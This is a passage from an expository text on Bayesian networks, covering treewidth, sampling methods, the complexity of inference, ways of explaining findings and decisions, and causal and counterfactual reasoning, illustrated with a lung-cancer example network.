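The time and memory needed to compute with a junction tree depend mainly on its largest clique, or group of variables. The table for a clique of three two-valued variables has eight rows, but the table for a clique of thirty has more than a billion. Treewidth measures how small the largest clique can be made.

Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024), in *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference*, define it as follows. Start from the moralised graph and arrange sets of variables in a tree that satisfies three conditions:

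- every variable is in at least one set;
- any two variables with a line between them appear together in at least one set;
- the sets that contain a given variable form a connected part of the tree.

The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest set minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement. The subtraction makes the treewidth of a tree equal to 1. The lung-cancer network has a treewidth of 2 because smoking, pollution and cancer are all connected to one another after moralisation, so one set must contain all three.

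The running time of variable elimination also depends on treewidth. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, define treewidth by the size of the largest table the program builds when it eliminates variables in the best possible order. For two-valued variables and a treewidth of w, that table has 2^(w+1) rows, and the running time is proportional to the number of variables multiplied by the number of rows. A network with 1,000 variables and a treewidth of 2 needs no table larger than eight rows, while one with 50 variables and a treewidth of 30 needs a table of over two billion rows. Peyrard and colleagues conclude that the number of variables is not the limiting factor, and that it is worth checking the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer.

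If a variable has ten parents, the treewidth is at least ten, because moralisation puts all eleven variables in one clique. Keeping the number of parents small doesn't guarantee a low treewidth, because many interlocking loops can also raise it. Finding the exact treewidth of a complicated graph can take too long, so programs use quick rules of thumb to find a reasonable elimination order. The width of that order is an upper limit on the treewidth.

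### Estimating the answer by sampling

When the tables would be too large, a program can simulate patients instead. It makes each patient a smoker with probability 0.30, draws the air quality, then draws cancer from the table row that matches those two values, and so on down the arrows. The simplest version, logic sampling, discards every simulated patient who doesn't match the findings. For a breathless smoker with a positive X-ray, it keeps only about 23 patients in 1,000.

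Likelihood weighting wastes fewer simulations. *Weighing and Integrating Evidence for Stochastic Simulation in Bayesian Networks* (Fung and Chang, 2013, dating from around 1990) calls it evidence weighting. The program fixes the findings and simulates only the unknown variables. It then weights each simulated patient by the probability of the findings given that patient's simulated values.

In the example, the program simulates pollution and cancer for a patient who smokes. If the simulated patient has cancer, the X-ray and breathlessness have a joint probability of 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.585. Without cancer, it is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The weight also includes the 0.30 probability of smoking, but that is the same for every simulated patient and cancels out. Of 1,000 such patients, about 32 should have cancer. Their total weight is 32 × 0.585 = 18.7, and the other 968 have a total weight of 58.1,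 so the estimate is 18.7 / 76.8 = 0.24.

This estimate equals the exact answer only because the simulation happened to produce the expected number of cancers. Runs with 26 or 38 cancers would not be unusual, and they would give 0.21 and 0.28 respectively. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

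Fung and Chang tested the method on a five-variable network about brain tumours, with 100 runs at each of five sample sizes from 100 to 2,000. For the same computing time, it was clearly more accurate than logic sampling. They called this evidence anecdotal, which is fair for one tiny network. They also identified the method's main weakness, which is that if a finding is almost impossible under most of the simulated values, nearly all the weights are close to zero and the method becomes as wasteful as logic sampling.

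Rare targets cause trouble too. Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, a 1996 paper, give a formula for how many samples are enough to estimate a probability μ by simple counting:

N = (4 / (μ × ε²)) × ln(2 / δ),

where ε is the permitted error as a fraction of μ and δ is the permitted chance of missing that target. Consider the probability that a patient has both cancer and a positive X-ray, which is 0.0105. To get within 10% of it with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 141,000 samples. For an event with a probability of one in a million, it asks for 1.5 billion. It also has an awkward circularity, since the number of samples depends on the probability that the program is trying to find.

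Pradhan and Dagum's method reduces both problems. To estimate how often the findings occur together with cancer, the program sets cancer to present instead of sampling it. For the breathless smoker, it then has only pollution to simulate, and the weight is 0.0053 in clean air and 0.0088 in polluted air. Because these weights differ so little, their average stabilizes after few samples. The program estimates the probability of the findings alone in a separate simulation, then divides the first estimate by the second. It stops each simulation when the accumulated weight reaches a threshold, so nobody has to guess μ. The probability that the result is off by more than the chosen error is at most a chosen small value. The method still takes exponential time when the tables of the findings or the target contain extreme probabilities.

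### Why no method is fast for every network

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always do it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the network's tables, then many other problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

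The proof encodes logical formulas as networks. Park and Darwiche illustrate it with the formula "not (x₁ or x₂), and not x₃". Each x becomes a variable that is true with probability 0.5. Each "or", "and" and "not" becomes another variable, whose probability table reproduces the logic using only zeros and ones. The variable for the whole formula is true only if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all false, which is one case in eight, so its probability is 0.125. In general, that probability is the fraction of cases in which the formula is true. Deciding whether a formula can be true is the best-known NP-hard problem, and anyone who could compute this probability quickly could solve it quickly by checking whether the probability is above zero.

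The probability also gives the number of cases in which the formula is true, and counting them is probably much harder than finding one. Finding a most probable explanation doesn't require counting, so it is in an easier complexity class, though it is still NP-hard.

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains a result published by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby in 1993, that guaranteeing even an approximate answer for every network is NP-hard. This holds whether the guarantee is absolute, with the estimate between p − ε and p + ε, where p is the true probability, or relative, with the estimate between p / (1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε). Allowing the program to use random numbers and occasionally fail doesn't help, unless a widely held belief about the limits of randomised algorithms is wrong.

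The logic puzzles show why this is true for the relative guarantee. A formula that can never be true has probability 0, and the guarantee permits only 0 as an estimate of 0. Even a very crude relative approximation would therefore distinguish the formulas that can be true from those that can't.

Sampling can quickly estimate the probability of a single event to within a fixed absolute error, say 0.001. But a posterior probability is one probability divided by another, the probability of the findings, and Pradhan and Dagum point out that absolute estimates of the two don't give a reliable ratio. If the findings have a probability of 0.0001, an error of 0.001 in the denominator makes the answer meaningless.

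All of these results concern the worst case. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a randomised algorithm that gives a relative guarantee in polynomial time when the number of findings is limited and the tables contain no extreme probabilities. Huggins measures extremeness by dividing the largest probability in the table for each value of a variable by the smallest. In the lung-cancer network, the highest ratio is 50, for the presence of cancer (0.05 against 0.001). In the logic puzzles, the ratio is infinite because the tables contain zeros. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle to approximation, even though tables of zeros and ones are the easiest kind for a person to read.

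### What a person can follow in the calculation

In the lung-cancer network, no arrows lead out of the X-ray variable, but a positive result still changes the probability of every other variable. Most people accept this after a short introduction. When Babakov and colleagues asked lay participants whether an abnormal X-ray could affect other variables, 103 correctly said it could, and 15 thought it could not because it has no outgoing arrows.

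The intermediate steps are harder to follow. Pearl argued in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* (1987) that message passing is inherently "transparent", because each step involves only variables that are related in meaning. His argument is reasonable for a small network. For example, a doctor could check the figure of 0.032, which is the average cancer risk for smokers.

A person explaining why the positive X-ray makes smoking more likely would probably say that the X-ray suggests cancer, and cancer suggests smoking. The variable elimination above instead calculated how often smokers and non-smokers have positive X-rays, and compared the two. It never computed the probability of cancer given the X-ray, which is 5.03%.

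The steps also depend on the order of elimination. If the program had summed out cancer before pollution, it would have produced the probability of a positive X-ray in four groups: 0.221 and 0.235 for smokers in clean and polluted air, and 0.2007 and 0.214 for non-smokers. It would never have calculated the smokers' cancer risk of 0.032, but the answer would still have been 32.1%. A list of the steps in either calculation would be accurate, but neither calculation is more the reason for the answer than the other.

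Some intermediate numbers are not conditional probabilities. Shafer and Shenoy (1990) remark in *Probability Propagation* that conditional probabilities often make the intermediate results easier to interpret, but that the divisions needed to obtain them are unnecessary if the user wants only the final probabilities of the variables. Before normalisation, one row of the junction tree's top clique contains 0.0073, the probability that a patient smokes, lives in clean air, has cancer and has a positive X-ray. A doctor could work out what this number means, but would hardly use it in an argument. A clique of twenty binary variables would have about a million such rows.

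*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (Nyberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual software for Bayesian networks still doesn't make the reasoning clear. Printing the program's calculations would not be enough to fix that, so methods that present inference as readable steps usually have to select or construct those steps separately.

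## What it means for a network to be interpretable

Although the steps of inference are hard to follow, researchers often list Bayesian networks among the models that need no separate explanation, because the parts of the network are readable.

### The transparency argument

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2021) makes the case with a medical example. In a diagnostic network the links between diseases and symptoms are intuitively clear, so the model counts as transparent. *Greybox XAI* (2022) puts Bayesian models among six types that always have at least the lowest grade of transparency. Spelled out, the argument runs:

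1. A person can read every arrow and every table in the network.
2. Whoever understands the parts of a model understands its answers.
3. Therefore a person can understand the network's answers.

The lung-cancer network satisfies the first premise. The trouble lies in the step from parts to answers.

Bayesian networks are hard to interpret partly because they can be very large. Billa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, define three grades of transparency. A model is algorithmically transparent if its mathematics is open to scrutiny from input to output. It is decomposable if a person can analyse each component separately. It is simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output. Any network with named variables and readable tables has the first two properties, but a person can follow its answers only if it is also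 simulatable. A patient reader can simulate the lung-cancer network with a pencil, but nobody can simulate the liver network, which has 448 variables and 908 arrows. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* classifies large decision trees as merely decomposable for this reason, and the same must be true of large Bayesian networks.

Even in a small network, someone can understand every part and still not see whether new evidence will raise or lower a probability. Suppose polluted air harmed only smokers, so that a non-smoker's risk of cancer in polluted air were 0.001 instead of 0.02. The new entry is as easy to read as the old one, and the arrows stay the same. In the original network, learning that a cancer patient lives in polluted air lowers the probability that the patient smokes from 82.5% to 51.7%. In the altered network, it raises that probability from 93.2% to 95.5%. The direction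 of the change depends on how the four cancer risks compare, so it can't be read from any single entry.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) write in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that "composition itself requires explanation." They imagine a model in which one component computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. A reader who understands both components still doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or lets them interact. A complete explanation therefore has to cover how the model combines its components as well as what each one computes.

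A Bayesian network's answers can be hard to interpret even though the rule for combining its tables is known. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of one completely described patient. Answering a doctor's question requires combining many such products, and the relations that determine the answer are spread across all of them.

Merry and colleagues also distinguish a model that is explainable, because an accurate explanation exists that its audience can understand, from one that somebody has explained. The transparency argument shows at most that Bayesian networks are explainable. That is still useful, because a radiologist who thinks 20% is too high a rate of false alarms can find the entry and dispute it. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, also separate the networks' clear record of dependencies from the harder matter of inference. They cite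 Daphne Koller, a leading researcher on such models, who describes the networks' interpretability as intermediate.

### Four things to explain

Whether a network is interpretable also depends on what the user wants to understand. Lacave and Díez distinguish explanations of the model, the findings (which they call the evidence) and the reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) adds explanations of decisions.

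| What needs explaining | A doctor's question |
|---|---|
| The model | How does smoking affect the risk of cancer in this network? |
| The findings | What would account for this positive X-ray? |
| The reasoning | How did these findings bring the probability of cancer to 24%? |
| The decision | Is 24% enough to order a biopsy, or should I find out more first? |

The transparency argument is strongest when applied to the model itself. Software can even express the probability tables as sentences. Lacave and Díez quote the output of a method by Marek Druzdzel: "Cold very commonly (p=0.9) causes sneezing", followed by an explanation that a cold doesn't affect the tendency of an allergy to cause sneezing. Elvira, a Spanish program for building networks, colours an arrow to show whether higher values of the parent make higher values of the child more likely. Its developers used these features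 to debug a medical network, and teachers can use them to show students how the concepts in a field are related. None of this requires any findings, so it doesn't answer the doctor's other three questions.

### The most probable explanation

To explain findings, a program looks for values of the unobserved variables that would account for them. Pearl's proposal was to take the most probable explanation, the single most probable assignment of values to all the unobserved variables:

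most probable explanation = the m that maximises P(m | findings).

According to Lacave and Díez, variables that come out as "present" or "positive" in the result are usually read as the causes that explain the findings.

After a positive X-ray, the lung-cancer network has four unobserved variables and 16 possible assignments. The most probable, at 42.3%, is a non-smoker without cancer or breathlessness who lives in clean air. None of these conditions could have caused the positive X-ray. The assignment was more probable before the X-ray, at 44.1%, so the result is slight evidence against the assignment that is supposed to explain it. The assignment still ranks first because such people are common and a fifth of people without cancer have positive X-rays.

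The network has no variable for whatever causes false alarms, such as an old scar. So even if its answer correctly diagnoses a false alarm, the doctor learns only that the patient is probably fine, and still doesn't know why the X-ray is positive.

The method also assigns a value to every variable, even irrelevant ones. Derks and de Waal tried it on the Asia network, a standard teaching example about lung disease. When they entered breathlessness as a finding, the most probable explanation was that the patient smoked and had bronchitis, which is sensible. The explanation also included values for the X-ray result and whether the patient had visited Asia, neither of which seems relevant to the breathlessness.

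Adding variables also lowers the probability of the most probable explanation. If the lung-cancer network had ten more variables, unrelated to the rest and each with a most likely value of probability 0.9, that probability would fall from 42.3% to about 15%. The explanation would still be the most probable assignment, but it would have about an 85% chance of being wrong about at least one variable.

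### Explaining only some of the variables

The obvious remedy is to choose the variables of interest and add up over the others. This is a maximum a posteriori query, or MAP query:

MAP answer = the m that maximises Σ P(m, other variables | findings),

where m now covers only the chosen variables and the sum runs over all values of the other unobserved ones. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, warns that authors have used "MAP" and several other names for both problems. An example from that survey is a patient with severe headaches, poor memory and a clear brain scan. A doctor asks which combination of metastatic cancer and Paget's disease, a bone disorder, is most probable, without asking about brain tumours or calcium levels. The answer is neither disease, which again leaves the headaches unexplained.

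It is tempting to skip the sum by finding the most probable explanation and reading off the variables of interest. This can give the wrong answer. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.4 and always produces symptom pattern A. People without the disease, who have a probability of 0.6, show patterns B, C and D equally often. Before anyone examines the patient, the possibilities are:

| Disease | Pattern | Probability |
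|---|---|---|
| Present | A | 0.4 |
| Absent | B | 0.2 |
| Absent | C | 0.2 |
| Absent | D | 0.2 |

The most probable assignment includes the disease, although the patient probably doesn't have it. A MAP query on the disease alone adds up the last three rows and correctly returns "absent". The error comes entirely from how finely the modeller divided the symptoms, since merging B, C and D into a single value, "other", would have made the most probable assignment correct too.

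MAP queries have the same weakness when the chosen variables include the finely divided one. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, discuss an example by Solomon Shimony about a Mr Smith, who either goes hiking or stays at home on his holiday. He is healthy with probability 0.8, and healthy people usually go hiking. Given that he is alive after the holiday, the best explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If the modeller replaces "hiking" with 100 equally likely trails, each trail gets a hundredth of hiking's probability, and the best explanation becomes that he was ill and stayed at home. Yet the probability that he was healthy, given that he is alive, is 0.84 in both versions.

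A MAP answer can at least come with a check on its robustness. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) examines which unobserved variables could change the best explanation if observed. For a patient with a positive X-ray, the MAP answer is "no cancer". Even if the patient were also a breathless smoker in polluted air, the chance of cancer would be only 34%, so no information about smoking, pollution or breathlessness could overturn the answer. This is useful to tell a doctor and doesn't require explaining the arithmetic.

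Choosing which variables to explain makes the computation harder. Finding a most probable explanation is NP-complete when put as a yes-or-no question, but checking any one candidate takes only a few multiplications. Checking a candidate for a MAP query requires summing over the other variables, which is itself an inference problem. Park and Darwiche proved that the yes-or-no version of MAP is complete for a class called NP^PP, which is roughly the set of problems a program could solve by guessing an answer and checking it, if inference took no time. Theorists think this class is considerably harder than NP.

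The disease example shows why variable elimination has trouble here. The program has to add up the probabilities of the symptom patterns before it compares disease with no disease. If it took the largest probability first, it would compare 0.4 with 0.2 and wrongly choose the disease. Having to do all the sums before any maximisation often rules out the elimination orders that keep the tables small.

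As a result, MAP queries can be hard in networks where ordinary inference is easy. De Campos (2010), in *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks*, proved that they remain NP-hard even when every variable has two values and at most two parents, and only one path connects any two variables. The lung-cancer network fits that description, but with only five variables, its MAP queries are still quick to compute. Approximating the answer is also hard in general. But de Campos found an algorithm that guarantees a small error in reasonable time if the treewidth and the number of values per variable are limited, as they are in many practical networks.

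### The most relevant explanation

Yuan and colleagues argue that probability is the wrong thing to maximise. They want an explanation to make the findings less surprising and to leave out whatever doesn't contribute. Their method, most relevant explanation, considers every combination of values for any subset of the chosen variables, and picks the one with the highest generalized Bayes factor:

GBF(x; findings) = P(findings | x) / P(findings | not x).

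This is the likelihood ratio, extended to combinations of values. It equals the odds of x after the findings divided by the odds before, so it measures how far the findings shift belief in x.

For a positive X-ray, "cancer" scores 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, the highest of any candidate. "Smoker" scores 1.10. "Healthy non-smoker", which was the most probable explanation, scores 0.93, and a score below 1 means the finding made the candidate less probable.

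The method drops irrelevant details without needing a threshold. Adding "smoker" to "cancer" leaves the top of the fraction at 0.90, because smoking has no further effect on the X-ray once the cancer is given. But non-smokers with cancer now belong to "not x", and they often have positive X-rays, so the bottom of the fraction rises from 0.200 to 0.201 and the score falls to 4.47. Yuan and colleagues prove that the score always falls when the extra variable is independent of the findings given an explanation that the findings support.

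An electrical circuit illustrates the method. Each of four gates, A to D, lets current through only if it is defective. Current can flow through A, or through B and then either C or D. When someone observes a current, B is the gate most likely to be defective, at 64.9%, but a defect in B alone would not let any current through. A MAP query returns "B and C defective, A and D fine", which is accurate but longer than necessary. The most relevant explanation is "B and C defective", with a score of 42.6, followed by some longer versions of the same explanation and then by "A defective", with 39.4. The longer versions are removed by discarding any explanation that contains a shorter one with an equal or higher score. The method also reproduces explaining away, since the score for a defect in A drops to 1.03 once B and C are known to be defective.

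In the Asia network, the method explains breathlessness by bronchitis alone, which scores 6.1, while the next candidate scores 2.0. Mr Smith's 100 trails don't affect the score for "healthy", because that score doesn't depend on how the modeller divides up the hikes.

Yet a high score doesn't make an explanation probable. Cancer is the most relevant explanation of the positive X-ray, but its probability given the X-ray is only 5%. The score would still be 4.5 if cancer affected one person in a million. A doctor who reads "explanation" as "diagnosis" would be badly misled, so the safest report would say both that the X-ray multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.5 and that the probability of cancer is now 5%.

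### Reasons for a decision

Suppose a clinic orders a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer is at least 20%. A smoker has a positive X-ray, but nobody has asked about breathlessness. The probability of cancer is 12.9%, so the clinic would not order a biopsy. The doctor might first want to know whether the answer to another question could change that decision.

Derks and de Waal recommend the same-decision probability, which is the probability that the decision would stay the same if someone observed certain unknown variables. If the patient is breathless, the probability of cancer rises to 24% and the clinic orders the biopsy. If not, it falls to 6.9% and the decision stays the same. The patient has about a 65% chance of not being breathless, so the same-decision probability is about 65%, and it is worth asking about breathlessness because the answer could change the decision. Asking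 only about air quality would be pointless, since the probability of cancer would stay below 20% either way.

Sensitivity analysis varies the probabilities in the network's tables rather than the patient's findings. For the breathless smoker, the decision to order a biopsy would stay the same even if the X-ray's false-alarm rate rose from 20% to nearly 26%.

Adnan Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has developed a different approach, which gives reasons in logic. Once a network has a threshold, it acts as a classifier, a function from inputs to decisions. If the clinic's doctor knows all four other variables, the rule is to order a biopsy for breathless smokers with positive X-rays, whatever the air quality. Smoking, breathlessness and a positive X-ray are together a sufficient reason for the biopsy. They guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are, but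 would not if any one of them were removed.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced these reasons under another name. Their example is a network that admits students on the basis of work experience, grades, an entrance exam and whether they are applying for the first time. An applicant with all four advantages gets in, for any of three sufficient reasons:

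- work experience and good grades;
- work experience, a first application and a pass in the exam;
- a first application, a pass in the exam and good grades.

Three reasons are manageable, but the number can grow quickly. Shih and colleagues also trained a network to infer the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. One Republican's classification had 30 sufficient reasons, and the shortest listed nine votes. A shorter kind of explanation lists only yes-votes that would preserve the classification even if all the member's other yes-votes became no-votes. Three were enough for this member, for example those on doctors' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. This explanation is easier to read but guarantees less, because it assumes the member's existing no-votes stay the same.

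To find such reasons, the program first compiles the network into a logical formula or a decision diagram that gives the same decision for every possible input. Compiling can take exponential time, even for a naive Bayes classifier, in which the features are independent given the class. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) showed that a program can quickly find a smallest sufficient reason for those classifiers' decisions without compiling them.

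Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, extended compilation to general networks with more than two possible decisions. They tested their algorithm on 554 two-class problems, the only kind the previous method could handle, with a four-hour limit per problem. It solved 492, while the previous method solved 166. On one problem, it cut the time from more than three hours to 12 seconds.

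In one multi-class example, a classifier diagnoses a patient with type 0, 1 or 2 of a disease. A patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate is diagnosed with type 2. The high blood pressure and positive scan are sufficient for that diagnosis. So is the combination of low or high blood pressure with a normal or high heart rate.

With three classes, "why type 2?" and "why not type 0?" have different answers. If the patient's blood pressure had been normal, the diagnosis would have been type 1 instead of type 2. To get type 0, at least two of the patient's results would have to change, for example to a negative scan and a low heart rate. A doctor worried about a particular alternative can therefore ask about it directly.

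Logical reasons have a guarantee that the explanations of findings lack, but they leave out the probabilities. The admissions network accepts one applicant with a probability of 0.56 and another with 0.997, and a sufficient reason doesn't show that the first decision was close. Sufficient reasons also leave out everything between the inputs and the decision. In the disease example, two unobserved conditions connect the disease to the test results, and neither appears in any of the reasons. A neural network that made the same decisions would have the same sufficient reasons, so the Bayesian network's readable arrows and tables contribute nothing to this kind of explanation.

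## When an arrow is a cause, and what a causal explanation adds

Someone who asks why a patient has cancer usually wants to know what caused it. A Bayesian network can help answer that only if its arrows represent causes, and the probabilities in its tables don't show whether they do.

### Different arrows, same probabilities

Drop pollution and breathlessness from the lung-cancer network. The chain smoking → cancer → X-ray remains, with a cancer risk of 3.2% for smokers and 0.29% for non-smokers, averaged over clean and polluted air. Bayes' rule supplies tables for the reverse chain, X-ray → cancer → smoking:

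| Variable and value | Given | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray: positive | – | 0.208 |
| Cancer: true | positive X-ray | 0.0503 |
| Cancer: true | negative X-ray | 0.0015 |
| Smoker: true | cancer | 0.825 |
| Smoker: true | no cancer | 0.294 |

For any given kind of patient, both chains give the same probability. For a smoker with cancer and a positive X-ray, the original gives 0.30 × 0.032 × 0.90 and the reverse gives 0.208 × 0.0503 × 0.825, both of which come to 0.0086. Patient records, however many we collect, therefore can't provide evidence for one chain over the other.

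Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply exactly the same independences. With suitable tables, they can then represent the same joint distributions. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring the arrowheads, and the same common effects of parents that are not linked to each other. The two chains are therefore equivalent to each other and to smoking ← cancer → X-ray. The graph smoking → cancer ← X-ray is not equivalent to these, because only in this graph is cancer a common effect of two unlinked parents. It would make smoking and the X-ray result independent, but smokers are slightly more likely than non-smokers to have a positive X-ray.

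In the full network, smoking and pollution are unlinked parents of cancer, so their arrows can't be reversed. The arrows from cancer to the X-ray and to breathlessness can't be reversed either, because each would give cancer another parent with no link to smoking. No other graph of these five variables is therefore equivalent to the original. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no unlinked parents, so all 120 ways of ordering the five variables give equivalent graphs. Missing arrows reduce the number of table entries and also make it possible to infer an arrow's direction from data.

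Latent (unobserved) variables weaken this evidence. Suppose a gene makes people smoke and raises their risk of cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The statistician R. A. Fisher defended a hypothesis of this kind in the 1950s. If everyone with the gene smokes and nobody else does, a network with arrows from the gene to smoking and to cancer can reproduce the probabilities of all five observed variables exactly. Verma and Pearl extended their rule to graphs with latent variables for this reason.

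Modelers often have a program learn the graph from data instead of drawing it from medical knowledge. Babakov and colleagues caution that the arrows in such networks often mark only dependence, so readers shouldn't take them as definite causal links.

### Seeing and doing

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, written do(X = x). To compute its consequences, a program performs what Pearl calls graph surgery. As Ambuehl and colleagues describe it, the program disconnects the variable from its usual causes and replaces it with a constant. The other tables stay as they are, which gives the formula

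P(all other variables | do(X = x)) = the product of P(V | parents of V) over every variable V except X,

with X fixed at x wherever it appears as a parent. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) calls this the truncated factorisation, since it is the ordinary product with one table left out.

The two chains now give different results. In the original chain, making someone smoke gives a 3.2% probability of cancer. In the reverse chain, no arrow leaves smoking, so the probability stays at 1.16%, the figure for the whole population. A campaign against smoking would therefore prevent cancers if the original chain were causally right, but not if the reverse chain were.

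Within the original network, observing a value and setting it can also have different effects. Observing a positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer from 1.16% to 5.03%. If a technician instead forces the film to read positive, that intervention cuts the arrow from cancer to the X-ray, and the probability of cancer stays at 1.16%. The gap can be much larger. Among patients observed to have cancer, 82.5% smoke, but if an accident gave lung cancer to people chosen at random, only 30% of them would be smokers.

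A causal Bayesian network is one whose graph gives the right answers for interventions as well as observations. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, state this as three conditions:

- The Markov condition holds under every intervention, as well as when nobody intervenes.
- Once someone has fixed a variable's parents, interventions elsewhere make no difference to it.
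- A variable responds to its parents' values in the same way whether someone set those values or merely observed them.

The gene hypothesis violates the third condition in the lung-cancer network. Under this hypothesis, people observed to smoke would have a 3.2% risk of cancer, while people made to smoke would have a 1.16% risk.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give an example where the mistake would kill people. A quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease. On a certain drug, resistant patients always survive and the others always die; without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Only resistant people show a particular symptom, and doctors usually prescribe the drug when they see it. Most people who get the drug are therefore resistant, so records would show that 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. Yet only 25% of the population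 would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did.

*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that the definition of a causal network adds nothing mathematically to an ordinary Bayesian network. A network is causal only relative to a list of probabilities under intervention, which somebody has to supply. This seems right about the mathematics, since the lung-cancer tables contain the same ten numbers whether or not the network is read as causal. But calling the network causal commits its builder to predictions about what interventions would do, which an experiment could prove wrong.

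Without causal assumptions, the same records can fit many causal arrangements. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers variables that are either all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. One of them might be a coin toss that the rest copy, directly or through one another. With five variables, there are 625 possible copying arrangements, and all of them produce identical observations. Experiments can distinguish them, because setting a variable to 0 forces everything downstream of it to 0 while the rest still vary. Doing this to each variable in turn reveals the whole arrangement. When the causal graph is already known, the graph and the joint distribution together determine the result of every intervention, provided that no combination of values has probability zero and there are no hidden common causes.

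### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a patient took a treatment and died, and her family asks whether she would have lived without it. Even a correct causal Bayesian network may be unable to answer this counterfactual question, which concerns a different past for the same patient.

Answering that question requires a structural causal model, which uses equations instead of probability tables. Each equation determines a variable's value from its parents and a background variable U, which represents everything else that affects it. All the randomness in the model comes from the background variables.

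Let X be 1 if the patient takes the treatment and Y be 1 if she survives, and let U be a fair coin, independent of X. Compare two equations that Emadi uses:

- Y = U, so the treatment makes no difference to anyone.
- Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

Under both equations, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. The conditional probability table for Y contains 0.5 in every row. A randomised trial would also show 50% survival in each group, whichever equation was true.

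For the patient who took the treatment and died, X = 1 and Y = 0. If Y = U, then U must have been 0, and she would have died without the treatment too. If Y = X xor U, then U must have been 1, and setting X to 0 gives Y = 1, so the treatment killed her. In this model, the treatment also saved every treated patient who survived, so the harm never appears in the averages. Emadi proves that no number of experiments that set variables to fixed values can distinguish the two models.

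*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) retells a version of this from Pearl as a betting game. In the first model, the player wins by guessing a coin toss correctly. In the second, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. The player wins half the time in both models. But a player who lost would have won with the other guess in the first model and still lost in the second.

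The calculation depends on carrying the inferred value of U over to the imagined case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) identifies this as an extra assumption that isn't needed to predict the effect of a treatment. It also points out that U has to include everything that, together with the treatment, would completely determine the outcome, and that it may be hard even to imagine what those things are.

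If the arrows in the lung-cancer network are causal, its tables can still narrow the answer. Among 1,000 smokers in polluted air, 50 get cancer, and 20 would have got it as non-smokers. If those 20 are all among the 50, smoking was necessary for the other 30 cancers, or 60%. If none of them are, smoking was necessary for all 50 cancers but protected the 20 other people.

| Per 1,000 smokers | Clean air | Polluted air |
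|---|---|---|
| Get cancer | 30 | 50 |
| Would get cancer if they didn't smoke | 1 | 20 |
| Share of the cancers for which smoking was necessary | 97–100% | 60–100% |

This share is the probability of necessity, the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. If smoking never protects anyone from cancer, the lower figures are exact. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from biology and can't be derived from the ten numbers.

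A fully specified structural model can also show what would have happened to particular groups under a different treatment, which an average effect does not show. In the drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived on the drug, and nearly 90% of the untreated survivors would have died on it. So the doctors were choosing their patients well, even though the drug would do harm if everybody took it.

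The same chapter proves that such gaps are normal. It sorts questions into three layers, which it calls seeing, doing and imagining, and shows that for almost all structural models, the answers at one layer don't determine all the answers at the next. "Almost all" has the same meaning here as in the proofs about faithfulness.

### Which event was the cause

Lawyers and doctors often ask what caused a single event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims of actual causation, such as the claim that David's 30 years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. The usual legal test for actual causation is "but for", under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

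The but-for test fails when one cause pre-empts another. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, and the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that repairs the test, and revised it in 2005. In Halpern's simpler version of 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

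1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if these had kept their actual values while X took a different value, the outcome would not have happened.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. (X may be a group of variables, and no smaller group may satisfy the first two conditions.)

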